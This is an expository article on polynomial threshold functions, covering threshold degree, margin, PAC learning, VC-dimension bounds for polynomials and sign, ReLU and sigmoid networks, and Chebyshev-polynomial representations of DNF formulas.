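# Polynomial threshold functions: expressive power, learnability, and what they say about neural networks

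## What a polynomial threshold function is and how its complexity is measured

A polynomial threshold function (PTF) has the form f(x) = sign(p(x)), where p is a real polynomial in n variables. It labels x as +1 where p is positive and −1 where p is negative. The inputs can come from any set in n-dimensional real space, as in *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009), but most of the theory concerns the Boolean cube {−1,1}ⁿ, whose points are strings of n bits. The degree of the PTF is the degree of p. At degree 1, the equation p(x) = 0 describes a flat surface with one label on each side, and the function is called a halfspace or linear threshold function. At degree 2, the surface can curve. For example, sign(1 − x₁² − x₂²) separates the inside of a disc from the outside.

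On bits, the smallest function that needs degree 2 is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two bits is true. Let −1 stand for true and 1 for false. Equal bits then multiply to 1 and unequal bits to −1, so XOR is sign(x₁x₂). No halfspace computes it. If sign(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) did, the sum would be positive at (1,1) and (−1,−1), and adding those two conditions gives 2w₀ > 0. The sum would also be negative at (1,−1) and (−1,1), which gives 2w₀ < 0, a contradiction. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) derives the same kind of contradiction from four inequalities for the complement of XOR. The other 14 of the 16 Boolean functions of two variables are halfspaces, and all 16 are PTFs of degree 2, as *Polynomial Threshold Functions, Hyperplane Arrangements, and Random Tensors* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2019) illustrates.

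Halfspaces entered the literature as a model of the neuron. In the 1940s Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a unit that fires when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and in the 1960s Thomas Cover, Saburo Muroga and others developed the theory of such functions, known as threshold logic. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a machine of the same period, could learn suitable weights whenever they existed. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked which patterns have suitable weights, first in their 1967 paper and then in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They let the machine add up evidence from small groups of points in a picture, and asked how large the groups must be. Groups of three are enough to tell whether a figure is convex, because a figure fails to be convex exactly when two of its points have a midpoint outside it. No fixed group size is enough to tell whether a figure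 is connected.

Later work has studied which functions polynomials of limited degree and limited coefficients can express, and how many examples and how much computing time are needed to learn such a function from data. It has also studied what the answers imply for neural networks, whose simplest unit is a polynomial threshold function of degree 1.

### Degree

The threshold degree of f is the least degree of any polynomial whose sign equals f on the whole domain. The term appears to come from Michael Saks, according to *Optimal bounds for sign-representing the intersection of two halfspaces by polynomials* (2009). Other names for it are "sign degree" and "voting polynomial degree". Minsky and Papert called it the order of a predicate, which they defined as the smallest k for which a weighted sum of functions, each depending on at most k points, can decide the predicate. The two definitions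 agree because any function of k bits is a polynomial of degree at most k in those bits.

Authors define sign(0) differently, but the choice doesn't matter on the cube. The cube has finitely many points, so adding a small enough constant to p removes every zero without changing any label.

When each xᵢ is 1 or −1, xᵢ² = 1, so every polynomial on the cube reduces to a weighted sum of products of distinct variables. Every Boolean function equals exactly one polynomial of this form, its Fourier expansion, whose degree is at most n. So every Boolean function is a PTF, and the question is how low its degree can be. A degree-2 PTF can compute some functions that no halfspace can, such as Minsky and Papert's predicate "exactly m of the inputs are on". With inputs written as 0 and 1, the quantity ½ − (x₁ + … + xₙ − m)² is positive when the count is m and negative for every other count, however large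 n is. Parity, the XOR of all n bits, needs the full degree n. Anthony (2026) proved in *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* that all but a vanishing fraction of Boolean functions on n bits have threshold degree n/2, rounded up or down when n is odd.

### Monomials as features

A polynomial is linear in its coefficients, and most of the algorithms for PTFs rest on this. List all products of at most K distinct variables, and let φ(x) be the vector of their values at x. For n = 3 and K = 2, Baldi and Vershynin give the example

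φ(x) = (1, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₁x₂, x₁x₃, x₂x₃).

If a is the vector of coefficients of p, then p(x) = a·φ(x), so the PTF sign(p(x)) is a halfspace in the new coordinates. With this feature expansion, any method for halfspaces also works for PTFs of degree K, but with more coordinates. The number of coordinates is N = C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,K), where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j variables out of n. For n = 100 and K = 2, there are 1 + 100 + 4950 = 5051 features. With real inputs, the 100 squares no longer reduce to constants, so there are 5151 features.

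The number of features, N, grows quickly with degree. With 100 bits, N is 166,751 at degree 3 and about 79 million at degree 5. At degree 50, the typical degree by Anthony's theorem, N is about 7 × 10²⁹, more than half the number of possible inputs. Methods of this kind are therefore useful only for functions of low degree.

### Coefficient norm and margin

The coefficient norm, the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector, measures how delicately a polynomial has to balance its terms, which degree does not. The norm is a useful measure only once the scale is fixed, because multiplying p by a positive constant changes the norm but not the labels. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) fixes the scale in its definition. Let X be a set of inputs in [−1,1]ᵈ, meaning that each input has d coordinates between −1 and 1. A function f from X to {−1,1} is a (K,M)-PTF if some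 polynomial p of degree at most K and coefficient norm at most M satisfies p(x)f(x) ≥ 1 for every x in X. So p must have the right sign on X and stay at least 1 away from zero there. When X contains real inputs of both labels, this forces a gap between the two classes, since a polynomial cannot jump from 1 to −1.

Complexity theorists often use integer coefficients instead and call the sum of their absolute values the threshold weight. *Hardness Amplification and the Approximate Degree of Constant-Depth Circuits* (2013) studies the trade-off between this weight and the degree. A polynomial with integer coefficients takes integer values on the cube, so its absolute value is at least 1 wherever it is nonzero. A PTF of degree K and weight W is therefore a (K,W)-PTF.

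The margin follows from K and M in a few lines. Scale the coefficient vector and the feature vector to length 1; the margin is then the smallest value of f(x) a·φ(x) over all inputs, which is the distance from the nearest input to the boundary. On the cube every monomial equals 1 or −1, so φ(x) has length exactly √N for every x. Before scaling, f(x) a·φ(x) is at least 1 by definition. Scaling divides it by the length of a, which is at most M, and by √N. Hence

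margin ≥ 1/(M√N).

When M is the smallest value that f allows at degree K, the best polynomial achieves equality in this bound. The bound also holds for inputs in [−1,1]ᵈ, because each monomial has absolute value at most 1 there, so φ(x) has length at most √N.

The margin of any function on the full cube is also at most 1/√N. The average of p(x)² over the cube equals the squared coefficient norm, because the product of two different monomials averages to zero, so a polynomial whose absolute value is at least 1 everywhere has norm at least 1. Juntas, the functions that depend on only a few of their bits, reach this limit. If f depends on K bits, its Fourier expansion has degree at most K and takes only the values 1 and −1, so its norm is exactly 1. Every function of K bits is thus a (K,1)-PTF, as Daniely points out. For example, a function of two bits out of 100 has margin 1/√5051, or about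 0.014.

The AND of two bits shows how the measures can trade off against one another. It is a halfspace, sign(1 + x₁ + x₂), but three of its four inequalities force each of the three coefficients to be at least 1, so the norm at degree 1 is at least √3. At degree 2, the expansion (1 + x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)/2 reduces the norm to 1 and widens the margin.

| Function | Polynomial | Degree bound K | Features N | Smallest norm M | Margin |
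|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of 2 bits | 1 + x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 3 | √3 | 0.33 |
| AND of 2 bits | (1 + x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)/2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| XOR of 2 bits | x₁x₂ | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Majority of 101 bits | x₁ + … + x₁₀₁ | 1 | 102 | √101 | 0.0099 |
| Parity of 20 bits | x₁x₂⋯x₂₀ | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 0.00098 |

In the table, parity has the smallest possible norm but the worst margin, entirely because of the number of features. A large norm can also make the margin small, even when there are few features. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, cites a theorem of Johan Håstad that some halfspaces on n bits need integer weights as large as 2 to the power of order n log n. Rounding real coefficients to integers increases their size by only a polynomial factor in n, so the coefficient norm of these halfspaces must also be of that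 order. Their margin is therefore tiny even though their degree is 1.

Writing bits as 0 and 1 instead of 1 and −1 is a linear substitution, so it doesn't change the threshold degree, but it can make the norm much larger. Parity becomes the product of the factors (1 − 2xᵢ), and multiplying this out gives coefficients of norm 5^(n/2), nearly ten million for 20 bits, where the other encoding had norm 1. Choosing a different polynomial doesn't help much, because Minsky and Papert proved that in the 0/1 encoding the coefficient on the product of all n variables must be at least 2ⁿ in size if the polynomial's values on the two classes are to differ by at least 2.

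Margin matters because it can replace dimension in a learning guarantee. Mycielski (1972), in *Book Reviews*, restated the perceptron theorem for two classes that some unit vector separates "with resolution δ". The number of corrections the learner makes then depends on δ and the length of the inputs, but not on how many coordinates they have.

### What it means to learn one

The standard model is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An unknown function f from a known class labels inputs drawn independently from some distribution D. The learner receives m labelled examples, an error tolerance ε and a failure tolerance δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a hypothesis h that disagrees with f on at most an ε fraction of fresh inputs from D. In the original version, the learner is told nothing about D and must succeed for every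 D. Many later results are weaker because they assume, for example, that the inputs are uniformly random bits or normally distributed.

A proper learner must output a member of the class it is learning, while an improper learner may output any hypothesis that is quick to evaluate. Much of the importance of PTFs in learning theory comes from improper learning. If every function in a class is known to have threshold degree at most d, one can learn the class by searching for a PTF of degree at most d that fits the data, even if the class is not defined in terms of polynomials.

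In both cases some function in the class fits the labels perfectly. Agnostic learning drops that assumption. Labels may be noisy, or no function in the class may match them, and the learner's error must come within ε of the best function's. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) gives the extreme example of labels that are coin flips. Nothing predicts them correctly more than half the time, so a learner that is right half the time has still succeeded.

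Learning has a sample cost, the number of examples, and a computing cost, the time to turn them into a hypothesis. They can be far apart. For a finite class of functions H, Servedio gives the bound

m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

and with that many examples any member of H that fits all of them will do. Consider functions of 1000 bits that depend on only 10 of them. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the 10 bits and 2¹⁰²⁴ functions on each choice, yet the logarithm tames both numbers: with ε = δ = 0.01, about 77,000 examples suffice. Finding the right 10 bits is another matter. When the distribution is arbitrary, according to Servedio, no known algorithm beats trying roughly every choice. A bound on m alone therefore says little about whether anyone can carry out the learning.

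### From one unit to a network

A unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, s = w·x + t, and applies an activation function to it. A sign unit outputs the sign of s, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs max(0, s), and a sigmoid unit outputs 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The sign unit is the McCulloch–Pitts neuron, and it is a PTF of degree 1 by definition. A single sigmoid unit with a cut-off at ½ has the same boundary, because its output passes ½ exactly where s passes 0. The sign function is flat on both sides of its jump, so gradient descent has no direction to follow, while the sigmoid has a nonzero slope everywhere and the ReLU has one wherever s is positive.

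Sign units can compute more when they are combined. Let one unit test x₁ + x₂ > 1 and another test x₁ + x₂ < −1, and let a third output 1 if either test succeeds and −1 otherwise. Together, these three degree-1 units compute XOR, which has threshold degree 2. Combining units can raise the threshold degree much further, and the AND of two halfspaces shows why. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the two weighted sums, and look for a polynomial that is positive exactly when both are positive. The product ℓ₁ℓ₂ fails because it is also positive when both are negative. The sum ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ fails because it is also positive when one is large and positive and the other is slightly negative. A sign unit avoids this problem by outputting only the sign of its sum, but a polynomial in the original inputs can need high degree to do the same.

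Suppose the inputs are divided into three equal groups, A, B and C. One halfspace is true when more inputs are on in A than in C, and another is true when more are on in B than in C. Minsky and Papert proved that the threshold degree of the AND of these two halfspaces grows without limit as the groups grow. Servedio reports a theorem of Alexander Sherstov that, when the weights are large, the AND of two halfspaces on n bits may need degree proportional to n. Growth can't be faster than that, because degree n is always enough. A network of three sign units can compute the AND of two halfspaces.

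## Counting arguments: how many functions polynomials and networks can realise

Counting lets us compare polynomials and networks as whole classes. It bounds how many different labellings a class contains, and from that how many examples are needed to pick out the right one.

The usual measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if its functions produce every possible labelling of them with +1 and −1. The VC dimension D is the size of the largest set the class shatters. In PAC learning, D replaces the ln|H| in the bound for finite classes. Whatever the distribution, a number of examples proportional to D, times factors that depend on ε and δ, is enough for any learner that picks a function in the class fitting them all. No learner can succeed with far fewer on every distribution. Suppose the inputs come uniformly from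 a shattered set and the learner has seen half of it. Every labelling of the other half is still possible, so if the labels are random, the learner gets about half of those points wrong, which is a quarter of the whole set.

### The VC dimension of PTFs

On real inputs, the VC dimension of degree-d PTFs in n variables is exactly N = C(n+d, d), the number of monomials of degree at most d. This follows in a few lines from the feature expansion φ.

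The feature vectors φ(xᵢ) of any N + 1 points xᵢ lie in a space of dimension N, so there are numbers cᵢ, not all zero, with Σ cᵢφ(xᵢ) = 0. We can choose the signs so that at least one cᵢ is positive. Every polynomial p of degree at most d then satisfies Σ cᵢp(xᵢ) = 0. But if p were positive exactly at the points with cᵢ > 0, every term of this sum would be at least zero and at least one would be positive. So no PTF of degree d produces that labelling, and the class cannot shatter N + 1 points.

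In the other direction, the monomials are linearly independent functions, so some N points have linearly independent feature vectors. Then for any labels y₁, …, y_N, the equations a·φ(xᵢ) = yᵢ have a solution a, so the class shatters these points.

With one variable the formula gives d + 1, because a polynomial of degree d changes sign at most d times. Halfspaces have VC dimension n + 1. On the Boolean cube, monomials with repeated variables are redundant, so N is the smaller sum C(n,0) + … + C(n,d). Anthony (2026) obtained this bound from the same expansion in *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*.

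### How many Boolean PTFs there are

The cube is finite, so one can also count the functions themselves. Let T(n,d) be the number of PTFs of degree at most d on n bits. Baldi and Vershynin proved that for every d up to n^0.9

(1 − C/log n)^d · nN ≤ log₂ T(n,d) ≤ nN,

where C is a constant. For fixed d this makes log₂ T(n,d) about n^(d+1)/d!, or roughly n bits of information per coefficient. They give no value for C, so the lower bound says little at a particular size such as n = 100. The upper bound holds at every size. At most about 2^500,000 of the 2^(2^100) Boolean functions on 100 bits are PTFs of degree 2.

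For degree 1, the upper bound of n² goes back to Thomas Cover and others in the 1960s. Saburo Muroga's recursive constructions gave lower bounds of αn² with α well below 1, and Yuri Zuev showed in 1989 that n² is correct to leading order. Jeff Kahn, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi later sharpened the estimate to n² − n log₂ n, with an error proportional to n. For higher degrees d, Michael Saks had a lower bound of C(n, d+1). At degree 2 this is about n³/6, while the upper bound is n³/2. In 1993 he asked for the true growth rate, which remained unknown until Baldi and Vershynin's theorem.

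Their proof moves from inputs to coefficients. Each input x defines a flat surface in coefficient space, the set of vectors a with a·φ(x) = 0. The 2ⁿ inputs give 2ⁿ such surfaces, all through the origin, and they cut the space into regions. Two coefficient vectors give the same function exactly when they lie in the same region, so counting functions means counting regions. A classical formula says that 2ⁿ hyperplanes through the origin of an N-dimensional space make at most

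2 · [C(2ⁿ−1, 0) + C(2ⁿ−1, 1) + … + C(2ⁿ−1, N−1)]

regions, which is at most 2^(nN). For two bits the formula gives 14 at degree 1 and 16 at degree 2, both exactly right. For three bits at degree 1 it gives 128, but there are only 104 halfspaces. The formula is exact only for hyperplanes in general position, and the points of a cube are not in general position: four corners of a three-dimensional cube lie on each face.

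The lower bound uses the fact that the number of regions is at least the number of different subspaces in which the hyperplanes intersect. Each such subspace corresponds to the span of some set of feature vectors, so it is enough to find many sets of inputs whose feature vectors have different spans. Emmanuel Abbe, Amir Shpilka and Avi Wigderson had shown, while studying error-correcting codes, that the feature vectors of randomly chosen inputs are linearly independent with high probability, as long as there are slightly fewer than N of them. Baldi and Vershynin proved the stronger result that the span of such a random set usually contains no other input's feature vector. Two different sets with this property have different spans, so nearly every choice of about N inputs out of 2ⁿ gives a different subspace, and the logarithm of the number of choices is close to nN.

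They conjecture that the region formula is nearly exact for every degree, including degrees proportional to n. This would imply that most Boolean functions have threshold degree n/2, up to rounding. Martin Anthony and Noga Alon had already proved independently that the threshold degree of most functions is at least about n/2, and Ryan O'Donnell and Rocco Servedio had proved that it exceeds n/2 by at most order √(n log n). Anthony's 2026 theorem has since closed the gap between these bounds.

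The logarithm of the number of functions is larger than the VC dimension by a factor of about n. For halfspaces, the logarithm is about n² and the VC dimension is n + 1. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension D can label m ≥ D points in at most (em/D)^D ways. The cube has 2ⁿ points, so the logarithm can exceed D by a factor of at most about n. Anthony notes that for halfspaces the ratio is as large as the lemma allows. Using the count in the bound for finite classes would overstate the number of examples needed by a factor of about n.

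### Warren's bound

A network is not linear in its weights, so the hyperplane argument no longer works. We can still swap the roles of inputs and weights, but the surfaces are now curved. Fix m inputs and let the network's W weights vary. Suppose for the moment that the output on each input is the sign of a polynomial in the weights, of degree at most D. The number of labellings is then the number of sign patterns that m polynomials in W variables can produce. This could in principle be 2^m, but Hugh Warren proved in 1968 that it is far smaller. His argument has four steps.

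1. Replace each surface pⱼ = 0 by two nearby surfaces, pⱼ = εⱼ and pⱼ = −εⱼ, with εⱼ tiny. To get from one sign pattern to another, a moving weight vector has to cross one of these surfaces. There are therefore at most as many patterns as connected pieces left over when all the surfaces are removed.
2. Choose the εⱼ so that the surfaces cross cleanly, meaning that any j of them meet in a smooth set of dimension W − j or not at all. Almost every choice works, by a theorem of Arthur Sard.
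3. The number of pieces is then at most the total number of connected components of all the intersections of j surfaces, for j from 0 to W. On a line this is the familiar fact that m points leave m + 1 intervals.
4. Each intersection of surfaces of degree D has at most 2(2D)^W components. There are at most 2ʲC(m,j) non-empty intersections of j surfaces, because pⱼ = εⱼ and pⱼ = −εⱼ never meet.

Summing gives the theorem as *Ordering Candidates via Vantage Points* (2023) quotes it, with a bound of 2(2D)^W times the sum of 2ʲC(m,j) over j from 0 to W. For m ≥ W this is at most 2(4emD/W)^W, so the number of points m is now in the base instead of the exponent. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) use a version with 2e in place of 4e in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*. Networks often produce the same polynomial twice, or the zero polynomial,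 and *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) shows that the bound on patterns of positive and non-positive outputs also holds in these cases.

### From sign patterns to VC dimension

Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum turned this into a general bound in 1995. Most networks do not compute a single polynomial, but often a fixed list of s polynomial inequalities decides the output, so that knowing which of them hold settles the label. With m inputs fixed there are sm polynomials in W variables, and Warren's bound allows at most (8eDsm/W)^W patterns. A network that shatters m points produces all 2^m labellings, so

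2^m ≤ (8eDs · m/W)^W.

Write t = m/W and take logarithms: t ≤ log₂(8eDs) + log₂ t. If t were larger than 8eDs, this would give t < 2 log₂ t, which is false for every t above 4. So t is at most 8eDs, and

VC dimension ≤ 2W log₂(8eDs).

(The case where m is below W is trivial.) Bartlett and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with one real input x, two ReLUs without biases, and output w₃·max(0, w₁x) + w₄·max(0, w₂x). Two inequalities determine which ReLUs are active: w₁x > 0 and w₂x > 0. Three more cover the possible outputs: w₃w₁x > 0, w₄w₂x > 0 and w₃w₁x + w₄w₂x > 0. With W = 4, s = 5 and D = 3 (the degree counts x as well as the weights), the bound is 66. The true VC dimension is 2, because the sign of the output depends only on the sign of x, so the network can choose only one label for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. Bounds of this type give the right growth rate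 for large networks, but they can be far off for any particular network.

The method works for networks because the number of inequalities s appears only inside a logarithm. A ReLU network with U units can be in 2^U states, depending on which units are active, and each state has its own polynomial. The logarithm reduces 2^U to a factor of U, so the VC dimension is at most a constant times WU. Bartlett and colleagues constructed networks whose VC dimension matches this bound up to a constant.

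### Sign and ReLU networks

Counting one layer at a time gives better bounds for networks with many units but few layers. The signs in the first layer divide weight space into regions. In a sign network, the first layer's outputs are constant within each region, so the second layer's sums depend only on the second layer's weights. Each weight is therefore counted once, and the VC dimension is O(W log W) at any depth. Cover and, later, Eric Baum and David Haussler proved this bound, and Wolfgang Maass constructed networks in 1994 that match it.

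In a ReLU network, the first layer's outputs within a region are still polynomials in that layer's weights, so the outputs of every later layer also depend on those weights. The bound becomes O(WL log W), where L is the number of layers. More exactly, L can be replaced by an average depth that is close to 1 when most weights are near the output and proportional to L when most are near the input.

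Bartlett and colleagues prove their lower bound, WL log(W/L) up to a constant, by storing labels in the digits of the weights. To shatter a grid of n × m points, they store the m labels of row j in the binary digits of one weight aⱼ. The first layer selects aⱼ, and the remaining layers extract its digits, several at a time, until they reach the label of the input point. Their upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant unless L is nearly as large as W. They also showed that a piecewise linear network can distinguish odd from even integers below 2^m only if m is at most of order L log(W/L), so extracting digits cannot give a better lower bound.

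For piecewise polynomial activations of degree 2 or more, such as the square of a ReLU, the upper bounds are O(WL² + WL log W) and O(WU), and the best lower bound is still the one for ReLUs. *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (2024) calls the gap between the upper and lower bounds large, and *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) still uses the older bounds of order W² and L²W log W for powers of ReLUs. Newer work has done more to extend the method than to tighten the bounds. *Erzeugunsgrad, VC-Dimension and Neural Networks with rational activation function* (2025) covers activations that are ratios of polynomials, and *Bounds on the realizations of zero-nonzero patterns and sign conditions of polynomials* (2024) counts sign patterns on an algebraic variety, which would cover weights tied together by equations.

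### One network in numbers

Consider a network with 100 real inputs, 50 hidden units and one output unit. Each hidden unit has 100 weights and a bias, and the output unit has 50 weights and a bias, so W = 50 · 101 + 51 = 5101.

Suppose first that all the units are sign units. One hidden unit is a halfspace with VC dimension 101, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma it can label m inputs in at most (em/101)^101 ways. Fifty of them together can produce at most (em/101)^5050 patterns. For each pattern, the output unit can produce at most (em/51)^51 labellings. If the network shatters m points, then

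m ≤ 5050 log₂(em/101) + 51 log₂(em/51).

At m = 53,600 the right side is about 53,582, so the VC dimension is below 53,600, or 10.5 per weight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the general bound for sign networks the same way.

A direct construction shows that the VC dimension is at least 5000. For any labelling of 5000 points in general position, the rarer label has at most 2500 points, which split into 25 groups of at most 100. Each group lies on a hyperplane that contains none of the other points, and two sign units can mark out a thin slab around that hyperplane. Fifty hidden units are enough for 25 slabs, and the output unit checks whether the input lies in any of them. The VC dimension is between 5000 and 53,600.

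With ReLUs in the hidden layer, the first factor stays the same, because it counts the possible patterns of which units are active on which inputs. Once this pattern is fixed, the output is a polynomial of degree 2 in all 5101 weights, so Warren's bound gives a factor of 2(4em/5101)^5101 in place of (em/51)^51. The VC dimension is then below 96,500.

### Sigmoid networks

The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) isn't made of polynomial pieces, so Warren's fourth step fails for it. Angus Macintyre and Eduardo Sontag used tools from mathematical logic in 1993 to show that sigmoid networks have finite VC dimension, but their method gave no useful number. In *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks*, Karpinski and Macintyre (1997) kept Warren's other steps and replaced the fourth with Askold Khovanskii's bound on the number of components for equations that contain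 exponentials. His bound has a factor of 2^(q(q−1)/2), where q is the number of exponentials. Up to W inputs pass through U units each, so q is about WU. Taking logarithms then shows that the VC dimension is O(W²U²), which is at most O(W⁴) because U is at most W.

For the network with 5101 weights, the explicit version of the bound is about 6.8 × 10¹⁰, more than a million times the figure for sign units.

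The true value is thought to be well below this upper bound. The best lower bound, of order W², comes from Koiran and Sontag's *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*. They first built a network of sign and linear units that shatters n² points with a number of weights proportional to n, by reading digits stored in those weights. They then replaced every unit with a sigmoid, which is nearly a step when its weights are huge and nearly a straight line when they are tiny. In *Bounding VC-Dimension for Neural Networks*, a report on the earlier stages of their work, Karpinski and Macintyre traced the (WU)² term in the upper bound to Khovanskii's method, which removes one exponential at a time. They expected to remove all the exponentials at once and reduce the term to WU, but that has not happened. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks*, from November 2026,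 still cites the 1997 bound for the general case. *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (2024), which extends the bound to networks that take graphs as inputs, attributes the bound's size to the present limits of the mathematics.

For binary inputs, however, the gap disappears for networks with one hidden layer. With the inputs written as 0 and 1, each weight w and hidden-unit bias b can be replaced by the new variables e⁻ʷ and e⁻ᵇ, so that the exponential e^(−w·x−b) is a product of some of the new variables. Multiplying the output by all the denominators, which are positive, leaves a polynomial with the same sign, so Warren's bound applies. In the example, the polynomial has degree at most 5051 and the VC dimension is below 96,900, almost the same bound as for ReLUs. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) lists general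 bounds of this type for integer inputs. The substitution doesn't work with more layers, because a sigmoid of a sigmoid is no longer a ratio of polynomials in these variables.

*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds* uses the same substitution to prove that some functions need large networks. The selection function takes a list y of n bits and an address x, and returns the bit of y at that address. Suppose a network computes this function. Changing y only changes the biases of the units that read y, so the network can label the n addresses in every possible way by varying those biases. An upper bound on the VC dimension therefore limits n. Pascal Koiran had used the 1997 bound in this way to show that a sigmoid network needs at least order n^(1/4) units, whatever its depth. For one hidden layer with s units and only the biases free, the polynomial has about s variables and degree about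 s, so the VC dimension is O(s log s) and the network needs order n/log n units. This bound is nearly tight, because O(n) units in one hidden layer are enough to compute the function.

| Activation | Upper bound on VC dimension | Best lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | O(W log W) | order W log W |
| ReLU, other piecewise linear | O(WL log W) | order WL log(W/L) |
| Piecewise polynomial, degree ≥ 2 | O(WL² + WL log W) and O(WU) | order WL log(W/L) |
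| Sigmoid | O(W²U²) | order W² |
| Sine | none | infinite |

In the table, W is the number of weights, U the number of units and L the number of layers. The lower bounds hold for specially built networks, not for every network of that size. The last row shows that the number of weights alone does not limit how many labellings a network can produce. The function sign(sin(ax)) has a single weight a, yet it can produce any labelling of suitably chosen points if a can be arbitrarily large. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample* (2026) covers a broad family of activations for which this cannot happen. The sine is outside this family only because it oscillates forever, and its restriction to any bounded interval is inside it.

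### What the count leaves out

The infinite VC dimension for the sine, the quadratic lower bound for sigmoids and the factor L for ReLUs all depend on weights with unlimited precision. If each weight is stored in b bits, the network computes at most 2^(bW) functions, so its VC dimension is at most bW whatever the activation. With 32-bit weights the example network has VC dimension at most about 163,000, even with sigmoids on real inputs. Limiting precision also reduces the count for polynomials. For PTFs of degree d with arbitrary coefficients, there are about n bits per coefficient, but if every coefficient has to be 1 or −1, there are at most 2^N functions, which is at most one bit per coefficient. Baldi and Vershynin list the count for coefficients bounded by a given size as an open problem.

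The VC dimension also does not depend on margin. A labelling that the class can produce only with a margin of 10⁻³⁰ counts the same as one with a margin of a half, although a learner that can rely on a large margin needs far fewer examples. The VC dimension is a worst case over inputs as well. The 5000 points that the sign network shatters are in general position with arbitrary labels, and real data may look very different.

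Because of these omissions, counting arguments cannot explain why large networks predict well. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a bound of order W log W gives no guarantee until the number of examples is at least comparable to the number of weights. It also notes that many networks in use have far more weights than examples and can fit arbitrary labels, yet still predict well on natural data. A sharper count could not explain this, because a class that can fit every labelling of its training set has a VC dimension at least as large as that set. The explanation has to come from which of the many fitting functions the training method picks, and a count does not distinguish between them.

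*Approximation and Learnability Via Networks with Finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (2025) shows that networks with finite VC dimension cannot closely approximate most functions on a large domain. For Boolean inputs, this follows from counting, since a network with W weights and one hidden layer of sigmoids realises only a vanishing fraction of the 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean functions on n bits unless W is nearly as large as 2ⁿ. The counting argument does not identify any particular function that a smaller network cannot realise.

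## Representation proofs: which functions need low or high degree

Most Boolean functions need degree about n/2, but counting arguments do not give the degree of any particular function. To prove that a function has low threshold degree, we only need to find one polynomial with the right signs, whereas proving that it needs high degree means ruling out every polynomial of lower degree.

### One AND term

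An AND of t literals, each a variable or its negation, equals the product of the literals written as 0s and 1s, which has degree t. A polynomial of degree about √t is enough to tell the true case from the false ones. Let y be the fraction of the literals that are true. Then y = 1 when the AND is true, and y is at most 1 − 1/t when it is false. Since y is a linear function of the input bits, a polynomial of degree d in y has degree at most d in the bits. So we need a polynomial in one variable that is large at 1 and small from 0 to 1 − 1/t.

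The best choice is the Chebyshev polynomial T_d, the polynomial of degree d for which T_d(cos θ) = cos(dθ). For example, T₂(z) = 2z² − 1 and T₃(z) = 4z³ − 3z. On the interval [−1, 1], T_d oscillates between −1 and 1. To the right of 1, it grows faster than any other polynomial of degree d whose values on [−1, 1] stay between −1 and 1. If 1 + η = cosh u with u > 0 and 0 < η ≤ 1, then u ≥ √η, so T_d(1 + η) = cosh(du) ≥ e^(d√η)/2. A degree of a few times 1/√η is therefore enough for a large jump between 1 and 1 + η.

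*Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings* (2026) states the result in a convenient form. We rescale the input of T_d so that [−1, 1 − η] maps onto [−1, 1], then divide by the value at y = 1. The new polynomial equals 1 at y = 1 and has absolute value at most ε on [−1, 1 − η], as long as d is at least ln(2/ε)/√η. For our AND, η is 1/t, so we can use degree √t · ln(2/ε), which is about 106 for 400 literals and ε = 0.01.

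### DNF formulas

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of ANDs, and each AND is one of its terms. Suppose it has s terms with at most t literals each. Build the Chebyshev polynomial for every term with ε = 1/(3s), and add them up. If no term is true, the sum has size at most 1/3. If some term is true, that term contributes 1 and the others take away less than 1/3, so the sum is above 2/3. Subtracting ½ gives a polynomial with the right sign on every input, and its degree is

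√t · ln(6s), rounded up.

For 1000 terms of up to 400 literals, this bound is 174. Klivans and Servedio, in *Learning DNF in Time 2^Õ(n^(1/3))*, proved a bound of the same order by raising a Chebyshev polynomial of degree √t to the power log₂(2s). The method also works when each term is a threshold function. *Polynomial Representations of Threshold Functions and Algorithmic Applications* (2016) gives degree O(√(1/ε) log s) for an OR of s such functions, where ε measures the gap between sums that pass the threshold and sums that fail. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs* (2025) relies on the same square-root reduction in degree.

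If the terms can be as long as n, this bound is about √n · log s. Earlier learning algorithms by Nader Bshouty and by Jun Tarui and Tatsuie Tsukiji already implied a similar bound. Klivans and Servedio lowered the exponent of n from 1/2 to 1/3 by removing the long terms first.

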